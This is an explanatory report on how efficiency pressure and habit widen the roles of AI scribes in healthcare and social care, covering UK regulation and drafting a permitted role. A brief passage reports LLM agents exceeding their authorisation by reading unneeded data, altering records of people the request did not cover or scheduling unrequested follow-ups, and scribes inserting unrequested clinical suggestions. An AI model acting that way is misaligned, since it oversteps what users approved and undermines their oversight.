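# How efficiency pressure and habit widen the role of deployed AI systems, and how to prevent it

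## What scope creep is and how it differs from a planned change

Scope creep, in the use of artificial intelligence (AI), is the gradual widening of a system's role beyond what people intended and assessed, without a deliberate decision to widen it. A hospital might buy software to draft clinical notes and find, a year later, that it also drafts referral letters and proposes blood tests, though nobody decided to add either task. The two main causes are efficiency pressure and habit. Managers and staff need to save time and money, and using a tool they already have is an easy way to do so. People also come to trust a tool that they have rarely seen fail.

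A wider role may turn out to be safe and useful. But the deployer, the organisation that puts the system to use, assessed only the old role, so it has no good grounds for judging the new one.

### Scope creep and function creep

The phrase began in project management. TechTarget's glossary entry *scope creep* describes features accumulating beyond a project's original parameters, with results that include extra cost and late delivery.

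Writers on technology and privacy have more often used the term "function creep" than "scope creep". Koops (2021), in *The concept of function creep*, gives its plain meaning as the expansion of a system beyond its original purposes. He notes that hundreds of publications a year used the term, but nobody had yet written a paper about the concept. He formally defines it as "an imperceptibly transformative and therewith contestable change" in a data-processing system's proper activity. This definition captures how each step looks like a bit more of the same, so nobody notices a change of kind, and people with reason to object never get the chance. Koops also points out that the term is pejorative, because calling a change function creep already implies that it needs to be debated.

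The Dutch-language work *Function creep and privacy* includes another route, in which someone links a system built for one function to data or systems built for another. A note-drafting tool that gains access to the whole patient record would be an example.

Kornweitz extended the term "function creep" to AI in general in *Change as a trace of dominant norms*, a lexicon entry for the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI. He treats function creep as a divergence between a system's initial purpose and its actual use, and mentions "scope creep" as another common name for expanding use. In his health example, researchers examined a program that scored patients' health risks. They found that it used the cost of past care as a stand-in for need, so it rated Black patients healthier than equally sick white patients. Kornweitz counts the researchers' own reuse of the program as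 function creep put to good ends, which stretches the term, since an audit is a deliberate act.

His main argument is more relevant to a hospital. He says developers build these systems to be repurposed, whereas most writers treat creep as an exception in a system that otherwise keeps to its purpose. The MHRA's *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (2026), guidance from the UK regulator of medicines and medical devices, gives his argument some support by describing products whose flexible underlying technology lets manufacturers quickly add more complex uses. If he is right, a deployer should expect a system's role to widen unless somebody prevents it.

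People who run health services use both terms, though not always about the same worry. Yasir Tarabichi, chief health AI officer at MetroHealth in Cleveland, was mainly concerned about wasted spending. He told Becker's Hospital Review's *The danger of AI scope creep in healthcare* that a product bought to summarise notes may next start listening to consultations, which another of his products already does. *Video-Algorithmic Patient Monitoring in Mental Health Inpatient Settings* (Gooding, Kennedy and colleagues, 2026) reports a fear closer to the subject of this report. At a 2021 workshop in Australia, some of the 16 participants expected camera-based monitoring of psychiatric patients to spread from night checks in a few rooms to day shifts, corridors and every bedroom. A hospital manager said of health systems that "these things just happen without people thinking about it properly". These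 were predictions, since Australian mental health wards did not yet widely use the technology.

### How an ambient scribe works

An ambient scribe records a conversation, transcribes it and drafts a note or letter. UK documents call the technology "ambient voice technology". These tools have spread fast. *Beyond AI Scribes* (Akula, 2026) cites a count of 1,744 US hospitals that had one by mid-2025, nearly two-thirds of those that run the Epic records system.

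Kuhn (2026), in *From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation*, sets out the stages:

1. A microphone in a phone, tablet or laptop picks up the consultation, and the device turns the sound into numbers by measuring the signal thousands of times a second.
2. Speech-recognition software converts those numbers into a transcript. Where the sound is ambiguous it selects a probable wording, and further processing may label who said what.
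3. A language model, a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting a likely continuation, turns the transcript into a draft note in the requested format.
4. The clinician reads the draft, corrects it and signs it.

Each stage works only from the previous stage's output. If a patient silently points to where it hurts, the transcript doesn't record it. If the software mislabels a speaker, the doctor's question can end up in the note as the patient's statement. Kuhn cites one study that found at least one error in 70% of drafts, and a simulated test of five products in which omissions made up roughly three-quarters of the errors. Omissions are hard to catch because nothing on the page marks the gap. The draft also reads smoothly even when it is wrong, and Kuhn thinks this may discourage the scrutiny it needs. Much depends on the fourth stage because the clinician is the only participant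 in the process who was in the room.

### An imaginary clinic

In a hypothetical clinic with a dozen doctors, managers approve an ambient scribe in January only to draft consultation notes, on the understanding that the doctor will read every draft in full before signing it. In March a doctor finds that the scribe can also turn a note into a letter to the hospital, and her colleagues copy her. In June a software update adds suggested clinical codes, the standard labels for conditions and treatments in a patient's record. By autumn the drafts also include proposed follow-up, such as a repeat blood test or an appointment in six weeks. Over the same months, the time a doctor spends on each draft falls from about two minutes to a few seconds. The managers have made no decisions about the scribe since January.

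The clinic is invented, but its steps have real counterparts. NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* lists letters, codes and suggested actions among scribes' possible outputs, and warns that users who type free-text instructions may unintentionally go beyond a product's intended purpose. PHTI's *Adoption of AI in Healthcare Delivery Systems* (2025) found that scribe companies in the US market were competing by extending their products to nurses, billing, referrals and orders. Some buyers welcome this. Marjorie Bessel, chief clinical officer of Banner Health in Phoenix, says in Becker's Hospital Review's *The next phase of ambient documentation* that she expects scribes to remind doctors of overdue tests and scans during or just after the visit.

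Akula, a data architect at a US health system, objects that most health systems are treating the move from documentation to decision support as an ordinary feature upgrade, when documentation is clerical work and decision support is medicine. She offers no survey to show that most systems do this, but the MHRA's examples support her distinction. They class reviewed letters and codes as administrative, and suggested diagnoses or treatment options as medical.

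### Five ways a role can widen

The clinic's scribe took on new tasks, which is the easiest kind of widening to see. A role can widen in at least five ways, and several may happen together.

- **A new task.** A scribe approved for notes also drafts referral letters.
- **A new group of patients or clients.** A scribe that the clinic tried out with adults starts to record children's appointments.
- **New users.** Nurses and receptionists begin to use a tool that the clinic assessed with doctors.
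- **More weight in the decision.** A home-care risk score, bought as one thing for a social worker to consider, comes to settle how many visits a client gets.
- **Less human review.** A doctor who used to read each draft in full now signs after a glance.

The first three tend to leave some trace, such as a new template, a different patient list or an extra user account, but the last two may leave none because they are changes only in what people do with the output. For example, the same version of the software can give a client the same score in January and in December, while the social worker who questioned the score in January just copies it down in December. *Toward fairness in artificial intelligence for medical image analysis* (Drukker, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes this in radiology, where a tool built only to measure features of a scan becomes a decision aid because the people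 reading the scan use it as one. The paper calls the mismatch between intended and actual use "deployment bias".

A change in how doctors review drafts alters the risk even if the software stays just as accurate. Suppose that 10 in every 100 drafts contain a serious error. If doctors go from catching nine of those ten to catching five, the number that reach patients' records rises from one to five. The error rate of the signed notes therefore depends on the reviewers as well as the software, and whoever approved the tool was relying on both.

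Automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output over other evidence or one's own correct judgement, helps to explain why the weight people give a system's output, and how closely they review it, can shift without anyone choosing it. Jinoos Yazdany, chief of rheumatology at San Francisco General Hospital, has described a consultation that ended with a clear decision to stop the drug tacrolimus because of serious side effects. The AI scribe's note read "Continue tacrolimus". A doctor who trusted that line over her own memory of the decision would be showing automation bias.

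Habituation is when a person pays less attention to something after meeting it repeatedly without consequence. A doctor who has read two hundred of the scribe's drafts and found nothing that mattered will probably read the next one less closely, even if she doesn't believe the scribe is cleverer than she is. When a whole team adopts the shorter check and regards it as the proper one, the sociologist Diane Vaughan's term "normalisation of deviance" fits better.

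### Accuracy decline, approved change and system misbehaviour

In scope creep, a system's job changes, though the model may still do its original task as well as ever. People easily confuse this with a loss of accuracy, which specialists call drift. *Identifying and understanding significant change due to drift when assessing AI models* (Rotalinti, Ordish and colleagues, 2026) cites a breast-screening system whose recall rate, the share of women called back for further tests, tripled after a software update to the mammography equipment. The AI model and its job had stayed the same, but the images it received had changed. The remedies differ too, with Drukker and colleagues recommending retraining and reassessment with recent data for drift, and, for deployment bias, watching how people actually use the system. Retraining the clinic's scribe would improve its letters but would not settle whether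 it should be writing them.

Scope creep can cause accuracy problems. Rotalinti and colleagues describe a hypothetical tool that analyzes speech for early signs of Alzheimer's disease. Its developers trained it on native English speakers from one region, and after a national launch it wrongly flags people with other accents as impaired. If nobody had decided that the tool was fit for those patients, its widened role would have caused the errors, and testing it only in the original region would not reveal them.

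An approved expansion and scope creep can leave an AI system doing the same work. The difference is that, with an approved expansion, someone with the authority to decide looked at the new use before it became routine. If the clinic's managers had considered letters in March, tried them on a sample, settled who would check them and recorded their agreement, the scribe would be drafting the same letters today. Manufacturers can plan changes too. Rotalinti and colleagues discuss predetermined change control plans, in which a manufacturer sets out in advance how it will modify a model after release.

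However, whether a change counts as scope creep depends on whose decision it was. The company planned the June update that added codes to the scribe, but for the clinic it was scope creep because nobody there decided to accept it. NHS England asks organisations to have a process for reviewing changes in functionality, though the stated purpose is only to check whether a change alters the product's regulatory status.

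Finally, a system can exceed its instructions. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) deals with this problem in agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks by operating other software. An agent may take a series of steps that each seem reasonable and still end up doing something its user did not authorise. It might read data the task does not need, alter the records of people the request did not cover, or schedule follow-ups to a one-off job. Scope creep can happen even when a system follows its instructions, as when the clinic's scribe drafts letters because doctors ask it to.

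A malfunction can still turn into scope creep. The MHRA notes that products built on generative AI sometimes perform outside their intended purpose without any prompting from the user. For example, an AI scribe might add an unrequested line to the end of a consultation note, proposing a cholesterol drug. The first time this happens, it is a malfunction, and the doctor deletes the line. The scribe takes on a new role once doctors start to look for that line and prescribe from it.

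## Writing down the role a system is allowed to have

To tell whether a scribe's role has widened, someone has to compare what it does now with what the organisation agreed to. A few hours of watching will show what it does now, but the agreement is hard to recover unless somebody wrote it down. By autumn, one of the imaginary clinic's managers might honestly remember approving "notes" in January, and another might just as honestly remember approving "paperwork". If the second manager is right, letters were part of the plan from the start, and writing them has not widened the scribe's role.

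Staff turnover makes this worse. A doctor who joined in July learned to use the scribe from colleagues who were already using it to write letters, so as far as she knows, that is what it is for. Function creep is hard to notice, as Koops pointed out, and it is even harder for a group with no record of the system's original role.

If the scribe's role is written down and someone still asks it for a letter, a colleague can point out that the clinic never approved letters. The managers then have to decide whether to approve them.

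### Why the manufacturer's document is not enough

The manufacturer will usually have already stated the product's intended purpose in its labelling, instructions and promotional material. A busy deployer might file these documents and treat them as its baseline.

The manufacturer writes its description of the product's intended purpose for all its customers. If it sells the scribe for notes, letters and codes, then letters are within the intended purpose even at a clinic that approved only notes. The manufacturer can also extend the purpose with an update, as happened at the clinic in June. The description doesn't track what staff do with the product either. The MHRA says that misuse by users does not in itself create a new intended purpose, so doctors could use the scribe in an unapproved way for years without the description changing.

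The deployer therefore needs its own document, the permitted role, which states what the system may do in that organisation, for whom, and with what human review. The permitted role will normally be narrower than the intended purpose. If it is wider, the organisation is planning off-label use (use outside the intended purpose), which can bring additional legal duties.

The English health service already divides safety paperwork in a similar way. NHS England expects the supplier of a scribe to complete one clinical safety standard, DCB0129, and the organisation adopting the scribe to complete another, DCB0160, with its own safety case, list of hazards and monitoring plan. NHS England's *Using AI-enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings* advises staff to check, before using a scribe, whether their organisation has approved it and what rules apply, which they can only do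 if the organisation has written the rules down.

### Intended purpose in UK law

The UK Medical Devices Regulations 2002 define a product's intended purpose as the use its manufacturer describes on the label, in the instructions and in promotional material. Websites, adverts and sales presentations all count. If that use is to diagnose, prevent, monitor, treat or alleviate disease, or is one of a few similar purposes, the product is a medical device and has to meet the regulations.

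On 29 July 2026 the MHRA published guidance applying these definitions to ambient scribes. Whether a product is a device depends on its purpose, which the MHRA judges from everything the manufacturer tells its customers, how the product is meant to work, and what it actually does. Being used in a hospital or containing a language model does not make a product a device.

This is why a general disclaimer does not settle the question. Suppose a scribe's label reads "not for diagnosis" while a slide in the sales presentation promises help in reaching one. The slide is evidence of the intended purpose just as much as the label is, and the MHRA will not accept the disclaimer as proof that the product is not a device if the manufacturer makes or implies a medical claim elsewhere. The MHRA also expects manufacturers to consider what a reasonable user would expect from the way they have designed and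 presented the product. (It regards warnings as the weakest way to reduce a risk in any case.)

A manufacturer that lets its product do more than its stated purpose could also be in breach of the DCB0129 safety standard and so lose the right to supply NHS organisations, according to *New MHRA guidance on regulation of ambient voice technology AI scribes*, an analysis by the law firm Bristows.

Deployers should read the sales material as carefully as the manual and keep dated copies of both, because the website may be different a year later.

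### The MHRA's nine examples

The MHRA works through nine products, five that are not medical devices and four that are.

| | What the product does | Medical device? | What settles it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Transcribes a consultation | No | It adds nothing to what people said |
| 2 | Summarises a consultation | No | It adds nothing to what people said |
| 3 | Sorts information into lists, such as problems, medicines or orders | No | It organises existing information |
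| 4 | Suggests clinical codes | No | It matches codes to terms somebody spoke aloud |
| 5 | Drafts a letter or discharge summary, and may draw on the patient's record | No | It presents existing information |
| 6 | Summarises, and offers "generated insights" | Yes | The insights include diagnoses, follow-up or treatment options |
| 7 | Summarises, exactly as in example 2 | Yes | The manufacturer claims that it guides diagnosis and treatment planning |
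| 8 | Saves transcripts without review, then chooses tests and orders them | Yes | It makes and carries out clinical decisions |
| 9 | Drafts a report from dictation and test results | Yes | It also suggests diagnoses |

In all five administrative examples, a clinician checks the output, and the manufacturer does not intend the product to add clinical conclusions of its own. Adding such a conclusion is the one change that turns the product into a medical device. Say a patient mentions that she is always thirsty, and the doctor replies that they will check her blood sugar. A scribe that only records this exchange is an administrative product. If the manufacturer adds a feature that writes "consider type 2 diabetes" underneath, the scribe becomes a medical device, even though the recording, the transcript and the rest of the note are unchanged.

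The MHRA treats the suggestion of clinical codes as administrative when the product matches a code to a condition that somebody named. A product that worked out a diabetes code from the patient's thirst might show an identical suggestion on the screen, but it would no longer fit that example, because it would be deducing a diagnosis that nobody had stated.

A product can also become a device without any change to its software. The scribe in example 7 has the same functions as the one in example 2, but one sentence in its marketing makes it a device.

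Example 8 is less helpful to a deployer because the product both stops waiting for a clinician's review and starts deciding which tests the patient needs. The MHRA gives no example of a scribe that only saves its own summaries unread, so it is unclear whether removing the review would be enough by itself. Every administrative example includes review, so a deployer would be unwise to assume that removing it wouldn't be enough.

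Crossing the line can oblige a manufacturer to have its product certified by an outside body. Medical devices are classed by risk, and this requirement applies from Class IIa upwards. The MHRA puts a product in Class IIa if, for example, it estimates the probability that a patient has a disease and clinicians are meant to rely on that estimate when they choose a treatment.

The clinic's scribe began with consultation notes, which match example 2. The March letters match example 5, and the June codes match example 4 as long as the software only picks up conditions that someone named. None of these uses makes the scribe a medical device, but the follow-up suggestions in autumn might. If the doctor said "let's repeat the blood test in six weeks" and the scribe listed it, it is still organising information. If the manufacturer built the scribe to propose the test on its own, the product belongs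 with example 6.

Letters and codes were both scope creep at the clinic. Neither they nor the doctors' hurried reading of the drafts came close to the regulatory line where a scribe becomes a medical device. A deployer that watches only for that line will miss most of the ways the role can widen.

### How the official view of summaries changed

When NHS England published its first guidance on ambient scribes on 27 April 2025, the official view of summaries was nearly the opposite. In *AI-Enabled Ambient Scribing in Healthcare*, a law firm's note on the guidance, Sinclair McAusland took the guidance to mean that a scribe is a medical device if it produces summaries that people use for a medical purpose, and described this as consistent with the MHRA's position.

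The earlier view depended partly on how easily a person could check the output. Under the older wording of NHS England's guidance, developed with the MHRA and the care regulator, whether a product was a medical device depended on its intended purpose and its "level of functionality". A tool that only transcribed was probably not a device, because a qualified user could easily verify the text. A tool that used generative AI to summarise counted as high functionality and "likely would qualify as a medical device". Tools that produced codes and letters that informed clinical decisions might qualify too.

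Few manufacturers appear to have acted on this. *Trust Me, I Might be a Medical Device*, a preprint, reviews 118 scribes that UK clinicians could find online in November 2025. Only nine explicitly claimed to be registered as Class I, the lowest class of device, and the reviewers could definitely find only six of those on the MHRA's register. NHS England had not yet launched its national supplier list then, which later required that registration.

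In its July 2026 guidance, the MHRA kept the test of intended purpose and dropped level of functionality as a separate test. The MHRA (2026) said in its press release that the guidance "does not change the law". That is true of the 2002 regulations, but the official reading of them had changed. In *Ambient voice technology regulation* (2026), techUK, the technology industry's trade body, welcomed the result and said that device status for these tools had always been a "cautionary, interim position". NHS England has since revised its own guidance to match.

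The MHRA defends its view of summaries by analogy. Software that displays a medical textbook may help a doctor reach a diagnosis, but its purpose is to reproduce the book. Likewise, a summary of a meeting between clinical experts may help people make decisions, but its purpose is to document the meeting. On this view, a consultation summary is a record, however useful it is, and the clinician who reviews it still relies on their own knowledge. Lawrence Tallon, the MHRA's chief executive, also gave a policy reason, saying that removing the ambiguity would speed up the adoption of lower-risk tools and give clinicians more time with patients.

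### The Royal College of Physicians' objection

The Royal College of Physicians, the professional body for hospital doctors, disagrees, arguing mainly that a summary already involves judgement. To shorten a twenty-minute conversation into half a page, the software has to select what is important enough to keep, and the doctor who later acts on the page relies on that selection. The College argues that where summaries inform diagnosis or treatment, it is hard to deny that the software provides decision support "in all but name". It also objects that similar products could face different rules because of how their makers advertise them, and that individual clinicians and trusts will now bear more of the responsibility for errors.

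The College is plainly right about advertising, since the MHRA's own examples include two functionally identical scribes with different legal status. On summaries, the two bodies are partly answering different questions. The law defines a device by what its manufacturer intends, and by that definition the MHRA has a good case that a summary is a record. The College is describing what the software does to the information, and the evidence supports its description. Most of the errors in the simulated test that Kuhn cited were omissions, which are the kind of error that bad selection produces. The textbook analogy is weak because a faithful copy of a book leaves nothing out.

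The MHRA relies on clinicians' review, so much of the practical disagreement is about whether reviewers notice what is missing. BMJ's *AI scribes* reports dismay among doctors and patient advocates that the ruling leaves clinicians to judge the accuracy of products that nobody has trained them to assess. One technical worry is that some sound may never reach the transcript, because the tool shrinks the file by discarding audio it treats as non-essential.

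A hospital or clinic may now receive a summarising scribe that is not registered as a medical device. TechUK points out that NHS trusts can still require device status when they buy. Whatever they choose, NHS England's *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026), a letter to trusts that Tallon co-signed, says they remain responsible for safe deployment. It asks boards to make sure that they understand each product's intended purpose and capabilities, and that their contracts let them manage changes in functionality, including when the supplier updates the AI model.

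The rules may well change again. Burges Salmon's *UK Regulation Of AI In Healthcare Will Move To Lifecycle Monitoring* (2026) reports that the MHRA has accepted all 44 recommendations of a national commission on AI in healthcare, though this does not immediately change the law. The prospect of further change is another reason not to define a permitted role by legal status. If the clinic had written that its scribe could do "anything that does not require a medical device", the official reading of that sentence would have widened on 29 July 2026 without any decision by the clinic.

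### The United States and the European Union

US law starts from a list of exclusions. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 removed several kinds of software from the definition of a medical device, including, as Faruq and Deoras (2026), in *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, set out, software for administrative support and for electronic patient records. Software that supports clinical decisions is also exempt if it meets all four of these criteria:

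1. It does not analyse medical images or signals, such as a heart trace.
2. It works with medical information about a patient, or with general medical information such as clinical guidelines.
3. It supports a health professional, or gives them recommendations, about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

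The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) revised its guidance on these criteria on 6 January 2026 and reissued it on 29 January, but did not change the criteria themselves. The main relaxation concerns software that offers a single recommendation instead of a list of options. *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Cooley, says such software can now qualify for the exemption. FDA officials gave a narrower account at a public briefing, transcribed in the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026). They said such software still fails the third criterion, but the FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules against it where only one recommendation is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria.

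Faruq and Deoras say that a list of follow-up options after a doctor's visit satisfies the third criterion. A US scribe that offered one could therefore stay outside device regulation if it also met the other three criteria. In Britain, a scribe would be a medical device if its manufacturer meant it to suggest relevant follow-up options.

The EU's AI Act defines intended purpose in Article 3(12) as the use that the provider (roughly, the manufacturer) intends, including the specific context and conditions of use. The evidence for this is the provider's instructions, promotional and sales material, and technical documentation. The definition is close to the UK's, but its mention of context and conditions should give a deployer more to work from. The Act places heavier duties on high-risk systems. Legal 500's *Navigating The Tricky Borders Of AI Scribes In Healthcare* (2026) explains that a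 medical tool is high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and the device needs an outside body's assessment. Views on scribes have varied, but the article describes a push towards treating them as devices, while the UK has gone the other way.

### A permitted role for the clinic's scribe

Before writing its page, the clinic needs to know what the scribe can do, because it cannot exclude a function it does not know about. NHS England publishes a list of helpful questions, such as whether the product can draw on the patient's health record, whether it prompts the user with recommended treatments or next steps, and whether the user controls what goes into other systems. The managers could put these questions to the supplier and then try the product themselves with an invented patient.

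Here is what they might have written in January.

| Entry | What the clinic allows |
|---|---|
| **Task** | Draft the note of one face-to-face consultation. |
| **Patients** | Adults who have agreed to the recording. No consultations through an interpreter. |
| **Users** | The clinic's own doctors, once they have completed the training. |
| **Data** | The sound recording of that consultation. No access to earlier notes, test results or letters. |
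| **Outputs** | One draft note, containing only what people said in the consultation. |
| **Required review** | The doctor who saw the patient reads the whole draft before signing it, corrects errors, adds anything important that is missing and deletes anything that nobody said. |
| **Excluded uses** | Letters. Clinical codes. Suggested diagnoses, tests, treatments or follow-up. Free-text instructions to the scribe. Saving a note that no doctor has signed. |
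| **Owner** | Dr Hallam, lead doctor for digital systems. Staff take requests for any new use to her, and she brings them to the managers. |
| **Review date** | 1 July, or sooner if the supplier announces a new function. |

The task and outputs already imply the excluded uses, but they are worth listing because a doctor who finds a "create letter" button will look for the word "letter" and may not stop to work out whether a letter is a kind of note. The exclusions need not be permanent. The clinic may have excluded letters only because it has not checked how well the scribe writes them.

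The page should name a person as the owner. If it named "the digital team" instead, the doctor who discovered the letter function in March might not have known whom to ask, and copying a colleague would have been easier. The page sets a trigger for review as well as a date, because a fixed date alone would have missed the June update by a few weeks.

Most of the work is in making the entries specific. Suppose the managers had filled in the required review like this:

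> A clinician reviews all outputs.

The requirement to review the output doesn't specify how carefully, by whom or when, although it sounds strict and resembles national guidance. A doctor who glances at the first two lines has arguably reviewed the output, and so has a colleague who never met the patient and couldn't know what the note leaves out. The requirement also permits someone to check the note a week after it went into the record.

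The version in the table fixes this by stating who reads the draft, how much of it, when, and what they are looking for. One test of an entry like this is whether an observer sitting beside the doctor could tell if she had done what it says. By autumn the clinic's doctors were signing drafts after a few seconds, and under the vague sentence they could all say that they were following the rules. The version in the table requires the doctor to read the whole draft, so if she signs a full-page note after three seconds, anyone who checks the entry can see that her review has slipped.

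## Finding where efficiency demands push that role outward

When the clinic's managers learn that doctors are signing drafts after a few seconds, they first need to find out what is pushing the doctors to read less and to use the scribe for more. Some of the pressure may come from the managers' own targets. Reminding everyone to read the whole draft is easier, but it will do little good if the timetable leaves no time for reading.

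### Rasmussen's model of drift

Jens Rasmussen's *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997) gives an influential account of how this pressure leads to industrial accidents. It draws on court reports of disasters such as Bhopal, Chernobyl and the capsizing of a ferry at Zeebrugge. Rasmussen argued that many people's ordinary decisions, made under pressure to cut costs, had gradually moved the organisations towards an accident. Accident reviews commonly blame human error, but if the last mistake hadn't set off the accident, another very likely would have done so later.

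He starts from the fact that no set of instructions settles everything about a job. People have to choose how and when to do things, and in practice nobody follows the rules to the letter. (Civil servants can go on strike by doing exactly that.)

Rasmussen pictures these choices as a space with three boundaries, beyond which the organisation fails financially, the workload becomes unacceptable, or the work is no longer safe. People constantly try small variations in how they work, which he compares to the jostling of molecules in a gas. Managers steadily push for lower costs, and staff discover for themselves which ways of working take less effort. Together, these pressures move the work away from bankruptcy and overwork, and therefore towards the limit of safe practice.

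People often can't see that limit until they have crossed it. Designers of hazardous systems build in several defences, so skipping one usually causes no accident. A doctor who signs a draft without reading it will mostly get away with it, because most drafts contain no serious error and a pharmacist or the patient may catch one when it occurs. Whether her shortcut is safe depends on what they do, but she may not know that the pharmacist now assumes a doctor has checked the note and has stopped querying odd doses.

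In *Going solid*, Cook and Rasmussen (2005) applied the model to hospitals and added a "marginal boundary", the limit an organisation agrees to stay within. When people cross this limit and no accident follows, it tends to move outwards. Cook and Rasmussen describe a hospital where staff routinely began operations expecting an intensive care bed to come free. One day none did, and staff had to cancel an operation after anaesthetising the patient.

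The clinic has put the limits of the AI system's permitted role in writing. Doctors can still ignore them, but the written limits will remain as they were in January.

### What the model does not predict

Rasmussen's diagram has no units, so the clinic can't use it to predict how fast its doctors' reading will deteriorate or how many extra appointments would be too many. Cook and Rasmussen call the model descriptive and say that only accidents show unambiguously where the limit of safety lies. Rasmussen insisted that researchers must analyse each type of system separately.

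The model also doesn't imply that every departure from the rules is a step towards harm. *Rasmussen and practical drift*, a set of teaching notes, quotes two safety researchers on this point. Sidney Dekker argues that deviations may be as common before safe outcomes as before accidents, and that investigators notice them only after something has gone wrong. Erik Hollnagel says drift is normally towards success, as people learn to handle uncertainty. The clinic's letters could be an example, if the scribe writes them well and the doctors read them.

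The evidence for the model comes mostly from accident histories, which leave out organisations that drifted without coming to harm. *Modeling Rasmussen's Dynamic Modeling Problem* describes a computer simulation that reproduced the drift. The simulation shows that the model's assumptions are enough to produce drift, but not how often it happens in real hospitals.

Rasmussen's model is most useful for showing a deployer where to look. He expected people to use up any extra safety margin and thought safety campaigns worked only while someone kept them going. He had more hope for making the limits visible to the people working near them. For an AI scribe, that means finding out where the demand for savings comes from and how much time it leaves for checking.

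### Why councils bought transcription tools

The closest evidence on efficiency pressure and scribes comes from social work. In February 2026 the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent British body that researches the effects of AI on society, published *Scribe and prejudice?*, a study based on 39 interviews across 17 local authorities in England and Scotland. Most interviews were with social workers who had used the tools, and the rest were with senior council managers and specialists from industry and universities.

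Oliver Bruff, a researcher on the study, presented it at CELCIS's webinar on children's social care, *What are the impacts of using AI transcription tools in social care?* He said every council was adopting the tools because it was short of resources, though councils hoped for different things. Some wanted to clear backlogs, others to keep staff by improving their working lives, and others to improve their records. Many expected all three at once and had not worked out which to give up if they conflicted. In *Fixing social care AI conflicts*, Bruff also mentions pressure from above, quoting the then prime minister Keir Starmer's rule that nobody should spend time on a task that AI can do better, quicker and to the same standard.

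Councils moved quickly, and an article also titled *Scribe and prejudice?* (Parker, 2026) reports that one tool was in use in 85 local authorities in 2025. Imogen Parker, an associate director at the institute, says tight resources encouraged light-touch pilots and sometimes pared-down procurement.

The councils' evaluations mostly measured efficiency. The usual measures were hours saved, assessments completed, visits per worker and waiting lists, according to a summary of the study by CASCAIDr (2026), a community interest company concerned with people's legal rights to social care. Some councils also asked about staff wellbeing or the quality of records. There was almost no systematic evidence on whether decisions had become better or fairer, or on how clients experienced the change. Bruff attributes this to the strong incentive to show a saving when a council buys a tool to cope with scarcity.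 He added that some councils had done much more thorough evaluations involving people with experience of care, and that others had wanted to but couldn't afford it.

Poor evaluation also occurs outside British councils. *Ontario Medical AI Scribes Found to Produce Dangerous Errors and Hallucinations* (2026), an entry in the OECD's monitor of AI incidents, reports that Ontario's auditor general found the province's AI medical scribes inadequately evaluated, although a government official disputed how serious the problem was.

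Counting only the hours saved can make scope creep look like success. Suppose one social worker saves ten minutes a record because the drafts are good, and another saves fifteen because she has stopped reading them. An evaluation based on time alone would count the second as the greater success.

### How staff used the tools, and who got the time

Social workers had a lot of freedom in how they used the tools. Some recorded a whole meeting and had the tool summarise it, while others took only the transcript and wrote their own report. Some never recorded clients and instead dictated their notes in the car between visits. Many preferred to use the tools only for meetings with other professionals. Some councils banned the tools from statutory assessments, while others allowed them if the client consented and the worker reviewed the output.

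Bruff also described shadow use, in which staff use AI tools that their organisation has not approved. A social worker who isn't part of any pilot might start transcribing meetings with Microsoft Copilot because the council already had a licence for it. No business case or evaluation would cover her use of it.

Most of the staff were enthusiastic. Some said the tools halved the time they spent producing documents, though others saved only two or three minutes at a time. Several said they could give clients their full attention because they no longer had to take notes. Some were working something like a nine-to-five day for the first time in years, and the tools especially helped some neurodivergent and disabled staff. Staff would lose these benefits if a council withdrew the tools to be safe.

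Councils used the saved time differently. In one that had bought the tool to reduce its backlog, social workers got through many more cases but still worked very long hours and were disappointed. In another that had bought it to improve work-life balance, staff were delighted to log off at five but didn't describe the same improvement in their work with clients.

Parker reports that most of the social workers felt the time was theirs to use, though one team leader warned that targets could change this. Bruff described junior managers setting weekly targets for how many people each worker should see now that the team had the tool, which suggests that the change had already happened in some places. There were too few interviews to show how common this is.

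Some workers checked a draft in two minutes, while others went through it line by line and saved no time. Parker argues that services should reserve the saved time for checking instead of absorbing it as an efficiency gain. Experiments are needed to determine whether the checking works.

### Dumfries and Galloway

Stephen Morgan, who runs social work services for Dumfries and Galloway Council in Scotland, described his council's experience at the same webinar. His children and families staff had been working an average of nine unpaid extra hours a week, and administration took up about a third of their time. He considered hiring more administrators, but could only pay for them by cutting front-line posts. Then he saw a demonstration of Magic Notes, a transcription tool from the company Beam.

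He first piloted the tool in the adult support and protection team because its work was complex and governed by statute, and because it had many vacancies. He said the tool saved "up to nine hours a week on average" on administrative work, which leaves it unclear whether nine hours was typical or the most anyone saved. Staff also reported feeling better and getting on top of their case records. The council then extended the tool to all of social work, making training compulsory but leaving use of the tool optional. It trained 1,100 staff, and nine or ten months later about 300 used it regularly.

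Morgan said he had been clear from the first day that this was "not a cost saving exercise". He knew that other areas had used the freed time to give social workers more cases, but his own staff were already too busy, and he wanted the time to go into better social work. So far the evidence for the benefits is his own account. After a year of full use, he plans to repeat the original study of how staff spend their hours, which will be a better test than the pilot figures.

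The wider use in Dumfries and Galloway was not scope creep, because a director with the authority to approve it did so after working with the council's information governance and procurement staff. He also obtained agreement from senior officers in partner agencies. Under limits he set, staff must edit every note and copy it into the records system themselves. Morgan also said he would refuse to use the tool if it began writing to that system directly.

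The same growth could easily have happened without him. Children's social workers might have heard about the tool from colleagues in the adult team and borrowed their log-ins, which would have extended it to a new group of clients without anyone's approval. Or team managers might have raised caseloads because of the nine hours. The software and its users would then have stayed the same, and the director's promise would still have formally applied, but staff would have had less time to check each record.

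The tool's role could also widen, less obviously, because of how Morgan describes it. He calls it a Dictaphone with a typist built in and says the council doesn't ask it to analyse data. He also says that he can ask it to pull out what particular people said about a subject. That may be harmless and even useful, but it is a little more than typing. Jed Meers, a law lecturer at the University of York, told the webinar that the comparison is a good one provided the tool does no more than it implies. If staff started asking the tool which families seemed most at risk, the council would be giving the public an outdated description of it.

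A decision to expand can also be based on too little evidence. The pilot took place with an adult team, and Morgan mentions no separate trial with children. The roll-out was properly authorised, but the pilot provided little evidence of how well the tool works with a seven-year-old.

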